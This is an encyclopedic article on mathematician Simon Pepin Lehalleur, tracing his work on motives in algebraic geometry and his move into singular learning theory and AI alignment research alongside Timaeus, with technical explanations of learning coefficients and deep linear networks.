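# Simon Pepin Lehalleur: from the theory of motives to AI alignment research

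## Career from Zurich to AI alignment research

Simon Pepin Lehalleur is a mathematician who trained in algebraic geometry, published on the theory of motives, then took up the mathematics of machine learning. The newer work centres on singular learning theory (SLT), the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings fit equally well. Bayesian learning assigns probabilities to a model's parameters and updates them as data arrive. Pepin Lehalleur has lectured on SLT, studied a simple family of neural networks with the mathematician Richárd Rimányi, and written on AI alignment with researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit.

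The study of singularities connects motives to AI safety. The parameter settings at which a neural network best fits its data often form a complicated shape, and Watanabe showed that the singularities of this shape largely control how a Bayesian learner behaves as data accumulate. Geometers have long had tools for studying singularities. In the lecture slides *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) noted that the central quantity of Watanabe's theory is closely related to a quantity in algebraic geometry. The latter is connected to many topics in the field, including motivic zeta functions.

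### Varieties, networks and alignment

An algebraic variety is the set of solutions of a system of polynomial equations, studied as a geometric shape. Examples include the circle x² + y² = 1 and the curve x² = y³, which has a sharp point at the origin. A point like this, where the shape is not smooth, is called a singularity. Geometers compare varieties using cohomology theories, which attach algebraic data to a shape to record features such as its holes. There are several such theories, and a motive is an object that mathematicians attach to a variety to hold the information common to all of them.

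A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does this in many small steps, each computed on a random batch of examples. Researchers treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the data distribution.

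A network with two weights is enough to show where the geometry comes in. The first layer multiplies its input by *a* and the second by *b*, with no non-linear step, so the output is *ab* times the input. If the right output is always zero, the loss is (*ab*)², up to a constant. It vanishes when *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, that is, on two lines that cross at the origin. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, gave this pair of lines as the first example of a much larger family of varieties. The crossing is a singular point, and the loss is unusually flat there. Increasing both weights by 0.1 from the crossing raises the loss to 0.0001, while the same change from the point *a* = 1, *b* = 0 raises it to about 0.012. The shape depends on the data. If the right output were equal to the input, the best weights would lie on the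 hyperbola *ab* = 1, which has no singular point.

For a function such as the loss, "singularity" has a slightly different meaning. It is a point where the function's value and its slope in every direction are all zero. Every point on the two lines is a singularity of the loss in this sense, but the loss is flatter at some points than at others, and Watanabe's theory measures how flat it is.

Low loss on the training data is only a means to good behaviour on inputs outside that data, which is called generalisation. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) defined AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. They treated alignment as one part of AI safety and set aside the question of whose purposes the system should serve, which they thought no less important. Alignment depends on generalisation because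 developers mostly convey what they want through examples and feedback during training, then rely on the model to behave accordingly in situations the training never covered.

### Zurich and Amsterdam

Pepin Lehalleur received a doctorate from the University of Zurich in 2015. Joseph Ayoub supervised the dissertation, *Motives of commutative group schemes and relative 1-Motives*, according to the entry *Simon Pepin Lehalleur* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online register of mathematical doctorates. Pepin Lehalleur's own publication list, *Research*, lists nine papers and four preprints in pure mathematics. More than half were written with the geometer Victoria Hoskins, and none concerns machine learning.

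By October 2023 Pepin Lehalleur was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam. European Research Council grant 864145 supported Pepin Lehalleur's part of the later work with Rimányi.

The new interest was already public a month earlier. From 18 to 21 September 2023 the university hosted an informal workshop on SLT, and Pepin Lehalleur's website carries the description, published as the University of Amsterdam's *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023). It gives a mathematician's reasons for caring about neural networks. Classical statistics assumes that a model has one best parameter setting and that the uncertainty around it follows a bell curve. Neural networks break both assumptions, since many different parameter settings compute the same function. They often have enough parameters to classify their training data perfectly but still do well on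 new data, which older theory struggles to explain. Watanabe had spent 25 years on a theory for such models, but researchers had only just begun to apply it to deep learning. They had lacked an efficient way to estimate its main quantity in a real network. A paper by Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei had just proposed one, the local learning coefficient, which measures a model's complexity, and the workshop set out to study it.

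Pepin Lehalleur was scheduled to give four talks in the University of Amsterdam programme, covering the difference between regular and singular models, the measurement of degeneracy, the main results of SLT, and how a Bayesian learner can switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another. Zach Furman introduced machine learning, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel introduced Bayesian statistics, and Stan van Wingerden showed how to compute the new estimate in practice. All three would soon be working for Timaeus. The programme was mostly mathematics, but the discussion topics for the last day included whether SLT is relevant to "out-of-distribution" generalisation, on inputs of a different kind from the training data, which is also a question in alignment research.

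### Timaeus and its people

Timaeus announced its founding in late October 2023. It aimed to make fundamental advances in AI alignment using ideas from mathematics and the natural sciences. It began with SLT and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The name comes from the dialogue in which Plato matched the elements to the regular solids. The founders called that theory wrong, but saw in it an early form of the idea that mathematics can explain nature.

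Their plan depended on the hypothesis that much of the important structure in a network forms in phase transitions, which are relatively sharp changes in what the network has learned. If so, people who can detect and interpret these transitions might catch dangerous capabilities or values as they develop. The founders acknowledged that nobody knew how common the transitions were, or whether they made a good target for alignment work. When a reader asked whether anyone had established them outside toy models, one of the researchers answered that nobody had yet done so in the strict Bayesian sense, though there was reason to be fairly confident that they existed.

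Four months later Timaeus reported progress on both halves of the plan. Researchers had accurately estimated the local learning coefficient in networks of up to 100 million parameters, though only in deep linear networks, which lack the non-linear steps of ordinary ones. They had also found discrete stages of learning, some previously hidden, in a language model of 3 million parameters. Because these stages were not always fast when measured in SGD steps, the group had stopped calling them transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. This result was encouraging, but it came from a very small model. Timaeus had also softened its claim, and now expected enough of the important structure to form in stages to make the approach worthwhile, without predicting that all of it would.

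Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology company before turning to AI safety. Van Wingerden had the same Amsterdam degree and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. At Timaeus, van Wingerden first ran operations and finances, and was director of engineering by the time of a hiring round that closed in January 2026. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach.

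The research agenda came from Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic. Murfet had moved towards learning theory before Pepin Lehalleur's first documented work on it. One version of the founding announcement credits Murfet with the agenda but does not list Murfet in the core team, while the version that Timaeus posted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Murfet in the team as research director. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus full time, as Murfet wrote in a profile for the mentoring programme MATS, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

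A looser group surrounded this core. Wei, a statistician, collaborated from Melbourne. Liam Carroll had written a master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks under Murfet, and later took a research post at the Gradient Institute that Timaeus helped fund, according to the Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, then a research assistant in an AI safety laboratory at Cambridge, later became one of Pepin Lehalleur's co-authors.

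Pepin Lehalleur belonged to this outer group. The October 2023 announcement lists Pepin Lehalleur under "Friends and Collaborators" as "Postdoc at University of Amsterdam", and Timaeus added that being listed did not imply agreement with its views. Even so, Pepin Lehalleur was close to the kind of recruit the founders had in mind. They thought that AI safety was short of senior researchers and that SLT could help bring established mathematicians, physicists and biologists into the field. They also accepted that a better theory of learning might speed up AI capabilities along with safety, and said they would decide project by project what to publish.

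In a September talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) explained the purpose of the work by comparing AI to the steam engine. Engineers of the Industrial Revolution needed a scientific understanding of their engines to prevent disasters, and Hoogland argued that the builders of AI need a comparable science of how data produce the structures inside a model.

### Collaborating from a university post

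Pepin Lehalleur was still working in academic mathematics when he began moving into the new subject. In spring 2024 he visited the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge during a special semester on geometry, and began the collaboration with Rimányi that led to their paper of November 2024. The SLT slides date from the same spring. Where they turn from geometry to statistics, he warned, "I am not a statistician", and asked the audience to treat the rest as "a noisy sample" of the true mathematical facts. He credited Murfet and collaborators with the recent applications to machine learning.

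In February 2025, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Farrugia-Roberts and five others released a position paper arguing that alignment requires an understanding of how training data shape a model. Its first three authors share equal credit. The 2023 announcement leaves open whether Pepin Lehalleur later joined the staff of Timaeus, but the affiliations on this paper suggest not. Four of the eight authors listed Timaeus, and two of these, Gietelink Oldenziel and Carroll, also listed a second institution. Pepin Lehalleur listed only the Korteweg-de Vries Institute. An author with a post at Timaeus could easily have added it, so Pepin Lehalleur was probably still an outside collaborator. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because addresses on papers can be out of date. Murfet, who moved to Timaeus at about that time, listed only a Melbourne address on the same paper.

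On 22 May 2025 Pepin Lehalleur gave two lectures at King's College London. The notice for them leaves the speaker's institution blank. The abstract (Pepin Lehalleur, 2025, *Singular learning theory and machine learning*) comes closer than the earlier lecture material to explaining the change of field. Pepin Lehalleur planned to cover the statistics, the singularity theory and the "various caveats" about applying SLT to realistic models, and then, if time allowed, to argue for an SLT-inspired view of "the role of generalisation in AI safety". This motive is intellectual rather than personal, but it fits the work of the previous two years, from a workshop where generalisation beyond the training data was a discussion topic to a paper that put generalisation at the centre of alignment.

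### The new organisation of 2026

In June 2026 the leaders and researchers of Timaeus founded a new organisation with members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The organisation was first called Sequent but was soon renamed Resolution, and it then announced a grant of $160 million. Timaeus had started less than three years earlier on a grant of $142,000.

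Hoogland named a founding team of seven in the post introducing the organisation. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute's alignment team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and more researchers from both groups joined them. The founders wanted the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and others working from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

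Pepin Lehalleur is not one of the seven. The last documented affiliation is the Korteweg-de Vries Institute, in February 2025.

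## Research on motives in algebraic geometry

Almost everything Pepin Lehalleur published before 2023 concerned motives. Alexander Grothendieck proposed them in the 1960s to explain why several seemingly different ways of computing the cohomology of a variety give matching answers.

A variety defined by equations with rational coefficients has Betti, de Rham and ℓ-adic cohomology. Betti cohomology measures the holes in the shape formed by the complex solutions. De Rham cohomology uses differential forms, which come from calculus. ℓ-adic cohomology uses coverings of the variety and works even over finite fields, where there is no such shape. For a smooth projective curve of genus *g*, whose complex solutions form a surface with *g* handles, all three give spaces of dimension 1, 2*g* and 1, but each theory also carries structure that the others lack. Grothendieck hoped that a "realisation functor"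 for each theory would recover that theory's cohomology from the variety's motive.

### Voevodsky's category

Vladimir Voevodsky built a category in which every variety *X* over a field has a motive M(*X*), with realisation functors to the usual cohomology theories. Hoskins and Pepin Lehalleur (2017), in *On the Voevodsky motive of the moduli stack of vector bundles*, list the rules that make this category usable. The motive of a product is the tensor product of the motives. Multiplying a variety by a line does not change its motive. The motive of projective *n*-space splits into *n* + 1 elementary pieces, Q{0}, Q{1}, ..., Q{*n*}, where Q{*i*} accounts for one dimension of cohomology in degree 2*i*. The maps between motives also recover the Chow groups, which classify subvarieties up to a kind of deformation and are not determined by cohomology alone.

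The objects of this category behave like complexes, which hold information in many degrees at once. There is no known general way to extract the part in one degree, as a topologist takes the first cohomology of a space. A rule for doing so is called a t-structure. In *Triangulated categories of relative 1-motives*, Pepin Lehalleur (2015) called the existence of the right t-structure a major open question and said that the general conjecture seemed inaccessible. Even over a field of characteristic zero, the conjecture would imply Grothendieck's standard conjectures on algebraic cycles.

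### 1-motives over a base

The thesis addressed the part of this problem that comes from curves. Pierre Deligne had defined a 1-motive as a homomorphism *L* → *G* from a lattice to a semi-abelian variety. A lattice is, up to a twist, a group of integer vectors. A semi-abelian variety is an algebraic group built from an abelian variety (the higher-dimensional version of an elliptic curve) and a torus (essentially several copies of the multiplicative group of non-zero numbers). One of the simplest 1-motives sends the integer *n* to *aⁿ* for a fixed non-zero number *a*. A smooth projective curve gives an abelian variety, its Jacobian, which classifies the curve's degree-zero line bundles. Removing points from the curve or gluing points together introduces the lattice and the torus.

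Voevodsky, Orgogozo, Barbieri-Viale, Kahn and Ayoub had already shown that, over a perfect field, the motives that come from curves have the right t-structure, and that Deligne's 1-motives are the single-degree pieces. Pepin Lehalleur let the curves vary in a family over a base. For example, the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x*² + *t* gives one curve for each value of *t*. For small non-zero *t*, the curve with its point at infinity is an elliptic curve, and its first cohomology has dimension 2. At *t* = 0, the curve crosses itself at the origin, the dimension falls to 1, and the multiplicative group replaces the elliptic curve. A theory over a base has to allow for such jumps.

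Pepin Lehalleur used Deligne 1-motives to generate a t-structure over the whole base, and showed that it agrees with the known one over a perfect field. He did this because he could not prove that the more natural plan, defining the t-structure point by point from the known answer at each point of the base, works in general. Deligne 1-motives over the base lie in a single degree of the t-structure he generated, and when the base is regular (roughly, has no singularities), viewing them this way loses no information about the maps between them. The paper also studies an operation that extracts the curve part of a more general motive. If the base admits a weak form of resolution of singularities, this operation sends constructible motives (those built in finitely many steps) to constructible motives.

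The paper appeared in *Advances in Mathematics* in 2019. It left open whether cutting a constructible 1-motive into degrees gives constructible pieces, and whether those pieces match ordinary cohomology after realisation. *Constructible 1-motives and exactness* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2017), published in *Documenta Mathematica* in 2019, answers yes to both under the same assumption about resolution. It shows that taking the degree-*i* piece of a 1-motive and then realising it gives the same result as realising first and then taking cohomology, for both the Betti and the ℓ-adic theory. It also shows that taking the pieces is compatible with restricting a family to another base.

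The proof first divides the base into strata so that a single-degree motive is a Deligne 1-motive on each one. In the family above, near *t* = 0, the strata are *t* ≠ 0 and *t* = 0. The proof then describes the motive over a dense open set and extends the description to the boundary, by induction on the dimension of the base. Vaibhav Vaish had answered the first question by a different method. Together the two papers establish what the general conjecture predicts for curves over a base. Pepin Lehalleur wrote in the first paper that there was "no idea" how to construct the t-structure for motives of surfaces and higher-dimensional varieties, even over a field.

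### Vector bundles on a curve

In his longest collaboration, Pepin Lehalleur and Victoria Hoskins computed the motives of particular spaces. A vector bundle of rank *n* on a curve *C* attaches an *n*-dimensional vector space to each point of *C*, varying algebraically. Its degree *d* is an integer that measures how much it twists. The moduli stack Bun is a space whose points are the bundles of a given rank and degree, together with their symmetries. Every bundle has symmetries, since one can multiply it by any non-zero number, and an ordinary variety cannot encode them.

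The 2017 paper defined the motive of Bun and conjectured a formula for it. Hoskins and Pepin Lehalleur (2018), in *A formula for the Voevodsky motive of the moduli stack*, proved the formula with rational coefficients, for any smooth projective curve that has a point defined over the base field:

M(Bun) ≅ M(Jac(*C*)) ⊗ M(BGₘ) ⊗ Z(*C*, Q{1}) ⊗ ... ⊗ Z(*C*, Q{*n* − 1})

In rank 1 the formula has no Z factors. The Jacobian parametrizes the line bundles, and BGₘ, the stack with a single point and the multiplicative group as its symmetries, accounts for their scalar automorphisms. The motive of BGₘ is the infinite sum Q{0} ⊕ Q{1} ⊕ Q{2} ⊕ ..., which is also the motive of an infinite-dimensional projective space. Each further rank adds one motivic zeta function. Z(*C*, Q{*i*}) is the sum over *j* of M(*C*⁽ʲ⁾) ⊗ Q{*ij*}, where *C*⁽ʲ⁾ is the variety of unordered *j*-tuples of points on the curve.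 These zeta functions are different from the motivic zeta functions that geometers attach to singularities. The formula does not depend on the degree *d*.

The proof approximates the stack by varieties. For a fixed point *x* on the curve, it uses the rank-*n* bundles contained in *n* copies of the sheaf of functions with a pole of order at most *l* at *x*. For each *l* these bundles form a smooth projective variety, and as *l* grows the motives of these varieties give all of M(Bun) in the limit. The first paper proved this and split the motive of each variety into pieces, but it did not determine how the pieces for one *l* map to those for the next.

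The second paper replaces each inclusion of bundles with a chain of inclusions in which the degree drops by one at every step. Each step amounts to choosing a point of *C* and then a point of a projective (*n* − 1)-space, so a chain of *N* steps contributes *N* copies of M(*C* × Pⁿ⁻¹). Forgetting the intermediate bundles recovers the original variety. Over most of that variety, each bundle has *N*! chains, one for each ordering of the points. Hoskins and Pepin Lehalleur showed that the action of the symmetric group on these orderings extends to the whole motive, and that the motive of the original variety is the part this action fixes. They extract that part by averaging, which requires dividing by *N*!, so the theorem needs rational coefficients.

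After this change, the step from *l* to *l* + 1 is simple. The motive of *C* × Pⁿ⁻¹ is Q{0} plus a remainder *R*, so its *N*th symmetric power is the sum of the symmetric powers of *R* up to the *N*th. Raising *l* just adds more powers. In the limit, M(Bun) is the sum of all the symmetric powers of *R*, and splitting *R* into pieces gives the factors in the formula. In 2018 it remained open whether the formula also holds with integer coefficients. The earlier paper appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Mathematics* and the later one in *Geometry & Topology*, both in 2021.

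### Rank 2 on the projective line

The projective line P¹ has genus 0, so its Jacobian is a point and contributes nothing. Let *q* stand for Q{1}, so that the coefficient of *qⁱ* is the dimension of the cohomology in degree 2*i*. BGₘ then contributes 1 + *q* + *q*² + ... = 1/(1 − *q*). An unordered *j*-tuple of points on the line is the set of roots of a polynomial of degree *j*, so the variety of such *j*-tuples is projective *j*-space. The zeta factor is therefore the sum of *qʲ*(1 + *q* + ... + *qʲ*) over all *j*, which equals 1/((1 − *q*)(1 − *q*²)). Multiplying the two gives the Poincaré series

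1/((1 − *q*)²(1 − *q*²)) = 1 + 2*q* + 4*q*² + 6*q*³ + 9*q*⁴ + ...

Michael Atiyah and Raoul Bott described the same cohomology in 1983 using gauge theory. Their generators come from the two Chern classes of the universal bundle on Bun × P¹, split according to the cohomology of P¹, which lies in degrees 0 and 2. The first Chern class gives a constant and a generator of degree 2, and the second gives generators of degrees 2 and 4. The polynomial ring on these three generators has exactly the series above. The proof of the motivic formula gives the same three generators, because here *R* is Q{1} ⊕ Q{1} ⊕ Q{2}.

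One can also check the series by counting. In 1974 Günter Harder found a formula for the number of bundles over a finite field, where each bundle counts as 1 divided by its number of symmetries. Hoskins and Pepin Lehalleur described their result, in its version for compact supports, as a direct translation of Harder's. For example, over the field with two elements, each bundle of rank 2 and degree 0 on the projective line is a sum of two line bundles of degrees *a* and −*a*, for some *a* ≥ 0. The bundle with *a* = 0 has 6 symmetries and the others have 2²ᵃ⁺¹, so the count is 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 1/3. The Poincaré series at *q* = 1/2 equals 16/3. The stack has dimension −4, because symmetries count negatively, so we divide by 2⁴ and get 1/3 again.

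### Higgs bundles and mirror symmetry

A Higgs bundle is a vector bundle *E* together with a Higgs field, a map from *E* to *E* ⊗ ω, where ω is the line bundle of differential forms on the curve. When the rank and degree have no common factor, the stable Higgs bundles form a smooth variety of dimension 2*n*²(*g* − 1) + 2. Hoskins and Pepin Lehalleur (2021) showed in *Selecta Mathematica* that the motive of *C* generates the motive of this variety. Rescaling the Higgs field towards zero reduces the problem to chains of bundles, which they handled recursively using tools from the earlier papers.

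Mirror symmetry concerns two variants of this space, for the groups SLₙ and PGLₙ. The SLₙ space fixes the determinant of the bundle and requires the Higgs field to have trace zero. The PGLₙ space is its quotient by the finite group of *n*-torsion points of the Jacobian. Both spaces map to the same base, and their fibres over a general point are essentially dual abelian varieties. Tamás Hausel and Michael Thaddeus conjectured that the two spaces have the same Hodge numbers, provided that those of the quotient include a contribution from the points fixed by elements of the finite group. Groechenig, Wyss and Ziegler proved the conjecture by integration over *p*-adic numbers, and Maulik and Shen then matched the full Hodge structures.

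Hoskins and Pepin Lehalleur (2022), in *Motivic mirror symmetry for Higgs bundles*, lifted the match to motives over any algebraically closed field of characteristic zero. Following Maulik and Shen's geometry, they built a map between the motives whose Betti realisation is an isomorphism. This is not known to imply in general that the map itself is an isomorphism, but it does for "abelian" motives, those generated by motives of curves. Much of the work therefore went into proving that the SLₙ space has an abelian motive. This took a new argument, since for a general complex curve *C*, the motive of *C* alone does not generate that of the SLₙ space.

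That last fact comes from joint work with Lie Fu. The three also proved that, when rank and degree have no common factor, the motive of the moduli space of stable vector bundles is the product of the motives of the fixed-determinant space and the Jacobian. Harder and Narasimhan had already shown this for cohomology. One paper with Fu appeared in *Electronic Research Archive* in 2022, and another, *Motives of moduli spaces of bundles on curves via variation of stability* (2020), appeared in the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society* in 2023.

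The mirror symmetry paper's title was later expanded to include arbitrary characteristic and "χ-independence", which means that the motive does not depend on the degree of the bundles. *Non-archimedean topological mirror symmetry* (July 2025) still cited the paper as a preprint.

### Hypersurfaces and exponential motives

Pepin Lehalleur's paper with Marc Levine and Vasudevan Srinivas, published in *Advances in Mathematics* in 2024, deals directly with singularities. Over the complex numbers, the two crossing lines *ab* = 0 have Euler characteristic 1, while the smooth hyperbola *ab* = 1 has Euler characteristic 0. The difference is the Milnor number of the crossing, a classical measure of how bad a singularity is. The paper uses a finer Euler characteristic whose values are quadratic forms, and the rank of the form is the ordinary Euler characteristic. This finer version distinguishes *x*²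 − *y*² = 0 from *x*² + *y*² = 0, which have the same Milnor number, although over the real numbers the first is a pair of lines and the second is a single point.

Their "quadratic conductor formula" computes the difference between the Euler characteristics of two projective hypersurfaces and relates it to a quadratic version of the Milnor number, as *Motivic nearby cycles and their monodromy at a singular point* (2025) explains. They also conjectured a more general formula, which Azouri's *Motivic Euler Characteristic of Nearby Cycles* (2021) proved in characteristic zero, under some conditions, for singularities that a single blow-up resolves. Of Pepin Lehalleur's papers in pure mathematics, the one on the conductor formula is closest in subject to the later work on learning, which assigns different numbers to singularities.

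With Martin Gallauer, Pepin Lehalleur turned to integrals that ordinary motives cannot explain. Integrating algebraic forms over algebraic regions gives numbers called periods, such as π and log 2. Allowing the exponential of a function inside the integral gives more numbers, including *e* and, conjecturally, numbers that are not periods in the original sense. The geometric input for these integrals is a variety *X* with a function on it, called a potential. *Exponentiation of coefficient systems and exponential motives* (Gallauer and Pepin Lehalleur, 2022) constructs motives for such pairs by adding one coordinate. It takes motives on the product of *X* with a line and treats those that do not vary along the line as zero. Two of these are multiplied using addition on the line, just as multiplying exponentials adds exponents. Most of the effort went into constructing this product at the level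 of higher categories.

The construction applies to many sheaf theories besides motives. Gallauer and Pepin Lehalleur left the realisation functors and a motivic Fourier transform to later work. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research whose list is marked as possibly incomplete, gives no journal for this preprint, the mirror symmetry paper or *Voevodsky motives of stacks of coherent sheaves on a curve* (2022). In the last of these, Hoskins and Pepin Lehalleur moved from vector bundles to the wider class of coherent sheaves.

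## Singular learning theory and the geometry of deep linear networks

In the 2024 lectures, Pepin Lehalleur set out SLT for data that are independent samples from an unknown distribution *q*. A model is a family of distributions, one for each setting *w* of its *d* parameters. The relative entropy *K*(*w*) measures how far the distribution for *w* is from *q*. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. For a neural network that predicts numbers subject to Gaussian noise, *K* is proportional to the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct, noise-free output.

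A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over the settings, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. With more data, the posterior concentrates on the settings where *K* is zero.

### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if *K* is zero at a single point and curves upwards from it in every direction, like a bowl. All other models are singular. Neural networks are almost always singular because different weights can compute the same function. For example, many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving those coming out does not change the output. Murfet told the podcast host Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that symmetries like this are the "boring" part, since every ReLU network has them. SLT is mainly about how some solutions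 are more degenerate than others.

To compare solutions, the theory measures how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the settings with *K* at most ε. If *K* is a sum of *d* squares, these settings fill a ball of radius √ε, so *V*(ε) is proportional to ε^(*d*/2). In general, for small ε,

*V*(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(*m*−1)

The exponent λ, which Watanabe calls the learning coefficient, is the real log-canonical threshold of *K*, and the whole number *m* is its multiplicity. When λ is lower, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases.

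The two-weight network with *K* = (*ab*)² has λ = 1/2 and *m* = 2. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of settings have *K* below 0.0001, and 0.8% have *K* below 0.000001. For the bowl *a*² + *b*², which has λ = 1, the corresponding shares are 0.008% and 0.00008%. Lowering the bound by a factor of 100 therefore divides the volume by about 7 for the network and by 100 for the bowl.

In simple cases, where *K* is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. Murfet gave the example of ten parameters and a sum of eight squares, where λ is 4 and two directions are free. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

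### Computing λ by resolving singularities

Volumes are hard to compute near a point where the set of minima crosses itself. To handle this, Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities supplies new coordinates in which the function becomes, near each point, a product of powers *u*₁^*k*₁ *u*₂^*k*₂ ... times a factor that is never zero. The Jacobian, which measures how the change of coordinates rescales volume, takes the same form with exponents *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Then λ is the smallest value of (*hᵢ* + 1)/*kᵢ*, and *m* is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value at the same point.

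Equivalently, λ is the value of *s* below which the integral of |*K*|^(−*s*) is finite. In the new coordinates, this integral splits into one-variable integrals of *u*^(*h*−*ks*), which are finite near zero exactly when *s* is less than (*h* + 1)/*k*. Therefore λ is always rational.

The function *x*²*y*²(*x* + *y*)² vanishes on three lines through the origin. Substituting *x* = *u* and *y* = *uv* turns it into *u*⁶*v*²(1 + *v*)², with Jacobian *u*. The coordinate *u* gives (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, and the other two factors each give 1/2. A second, similar substitution covers the remaining direction and gives the same values, so λ = 1/3. The multiplicity is 1, although the slide with this example lists it as 3.

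### From λ to prediction error

The free energy *Fₙ* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole model, averaged over the prior, assigns to *n* data points. To find it one has to estimate an integral of e^(−*nK*), which shrinks like *n*^(−λ)(log *n*)^(*m*−1). But the learner has only a noisy version of *K*, computed from the sample. Watanabe showed that in Hironaka's coordinates the noise, divided by the square root of *K* and suitably scaled, settles down to a Gaussian process as *n* grows. This makes the noise manageable, and gives

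*Fₙ* = *nLₙ*(*w*₀) + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + a bounded random term

Here *Lₙ*(*w*₀) is the average loss on the data at an optimal setting *w*₀. To leading order, the free energy is *nLₙ*(*w*₀) + λ log *n*. The first term measures accuracy and the second measures complexity.

The formula for the generalisation error follows from this one. The error is the relative entropy between the true distribution and the learner's prediction, which averages over the posterior. Its expected value equals the expected increase in free energy from adding one data point, minus the entropy of the true distribution. Since λ log(*n* + 1) − λ log *n* is close to λ/*n*, the expected error is about λ/*n*.

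For a regular model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2 and the error is *d*/(2*n*), so every added parameter increases the error. Since λ never exceeds *d*/2, a singular model does at least as well as a regular one of the same size, provided both can represent the truth. Adding parameters to a singular model need not raise λ. This may explain why very large networks can generalise, although the theorem applies to Bayesian learners, not to SGD.

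### Estimating λ in a trained network

The exact value of λ depends on the unknown distribution *q*, so in practice one can almost never calculate it. Lau and colleagues estimate a local version, the local learning coefficient, near a single trained setting *w*\*. They sample settings around *w*\*, favouring those with low loss and penalising distance from *w*\*. The estimate is

(*n*/log *n*) × (average loss of the samples − loss at *w*\*)

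If the loss is flat around *w*\*, the samples have almost the same loss as *w*\* and the estimate is low. For a sum of *d* squares, each square contributes 1/2 on average, which gives the correct value *d*/2.

The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step resembles a step of SGD on a small batch, with added random noise and a pull back towards *w*\*, and takes about as much computation. This made it possible to compute the estimate for the networks of 100 million parameters on which Timaeus reported. Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, under different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses fell to zero. The estimate therefore reflected differences that the training loss did not, though the experiment does not establish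 that lower complexity caused the better accuracy.

### The link to algebraic geometry

Algebraic geometers have studied the parallel invariant for complex functions, the log-canonical threshold, far more than the real one. The lectures list the complex threshold's connections to other parts of the subject, including canonical singularities, multiplier ideals, Bernstein–Sato polynomials, the Hodge theory of vanishing cycles, jet schemes, singularities in positive characteristic, and the poles of *p*-adic and motivic zeta functions. Pepin Lehalleur then asked which of these connections extend to the real threshold, and which matter for statistics.

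The complex results do not carry over directly to the real case. For *x*² + *y*² + *z*², the complex threshold is 1 and the real one is 3/2, because the complex zeros form a cone while the only real zero is the origin.

*Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, November 2026) gave a partial answer. An *n*-jet is a polynomial curve *w*(*t*) of degree at most *n*. The motivic zeta function of a singularity of a function *f* is a power series whose *n*th coefficient records the space of *n*-jets along which *f* vanishes to order exactly *n*. Jaudon proved that the largest pole of the real version of this zeta function is always −λ.

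Jets also give λ directly. *The dimension of jet schemes of singular varieties* (2014) explains that, in the complex case, the threshold determines how fast the dimensions of the jet spaces grow. Jaudon proved the real counterpart. For (*ab*)² and odd *n*, the jets along which the function vanishes beyond order *n* form a space of dimension 3(*n* + 1)/2. Dividing this by *n* + 1 and subtracting from the number of parameters gives 2 − 3/2 = 1/2, which is λ. Other properties of the complex threshold fail over the real numbers, so Pepin Lehalleur's first question has no uniform answer. These results do not address the second question. The 2024 paper with Rimányi cites a forthcoming article by Pepin Lehalleur on real jets and the real threshold.

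### Matrices with a fixed product

Both λ and the shape of the set of minima are now known exactly for deep linear networks. Such a network has layers of widths *d*₀, ..., *d_N* and multiplies its input by the product of *N* weight matrices. If the correct function is multiplication by a matrix *B*, then to find λ we can take *K* to be the sum of the squared entries of the difference between this product and *B*. The minima are the tuples of matrices whose product is *B*.

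Miki Aoyagi, a mathematician at Nihon University, had already found λ for these networks. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restated the formula. For *B* = 0, one first selects the ℓ + 1 narrowest layers, where an inequality between the widths determines ℓ. If their widths are *M*₁, ..., *M*₍ℓ₊₁₎, with sum *S*, then

λ = *a*(ℓ − *a*)/4ℓ + *S*²/4ℓ − (*M*₁² + ... + *M*₍ℓ₊₁₎²)/4

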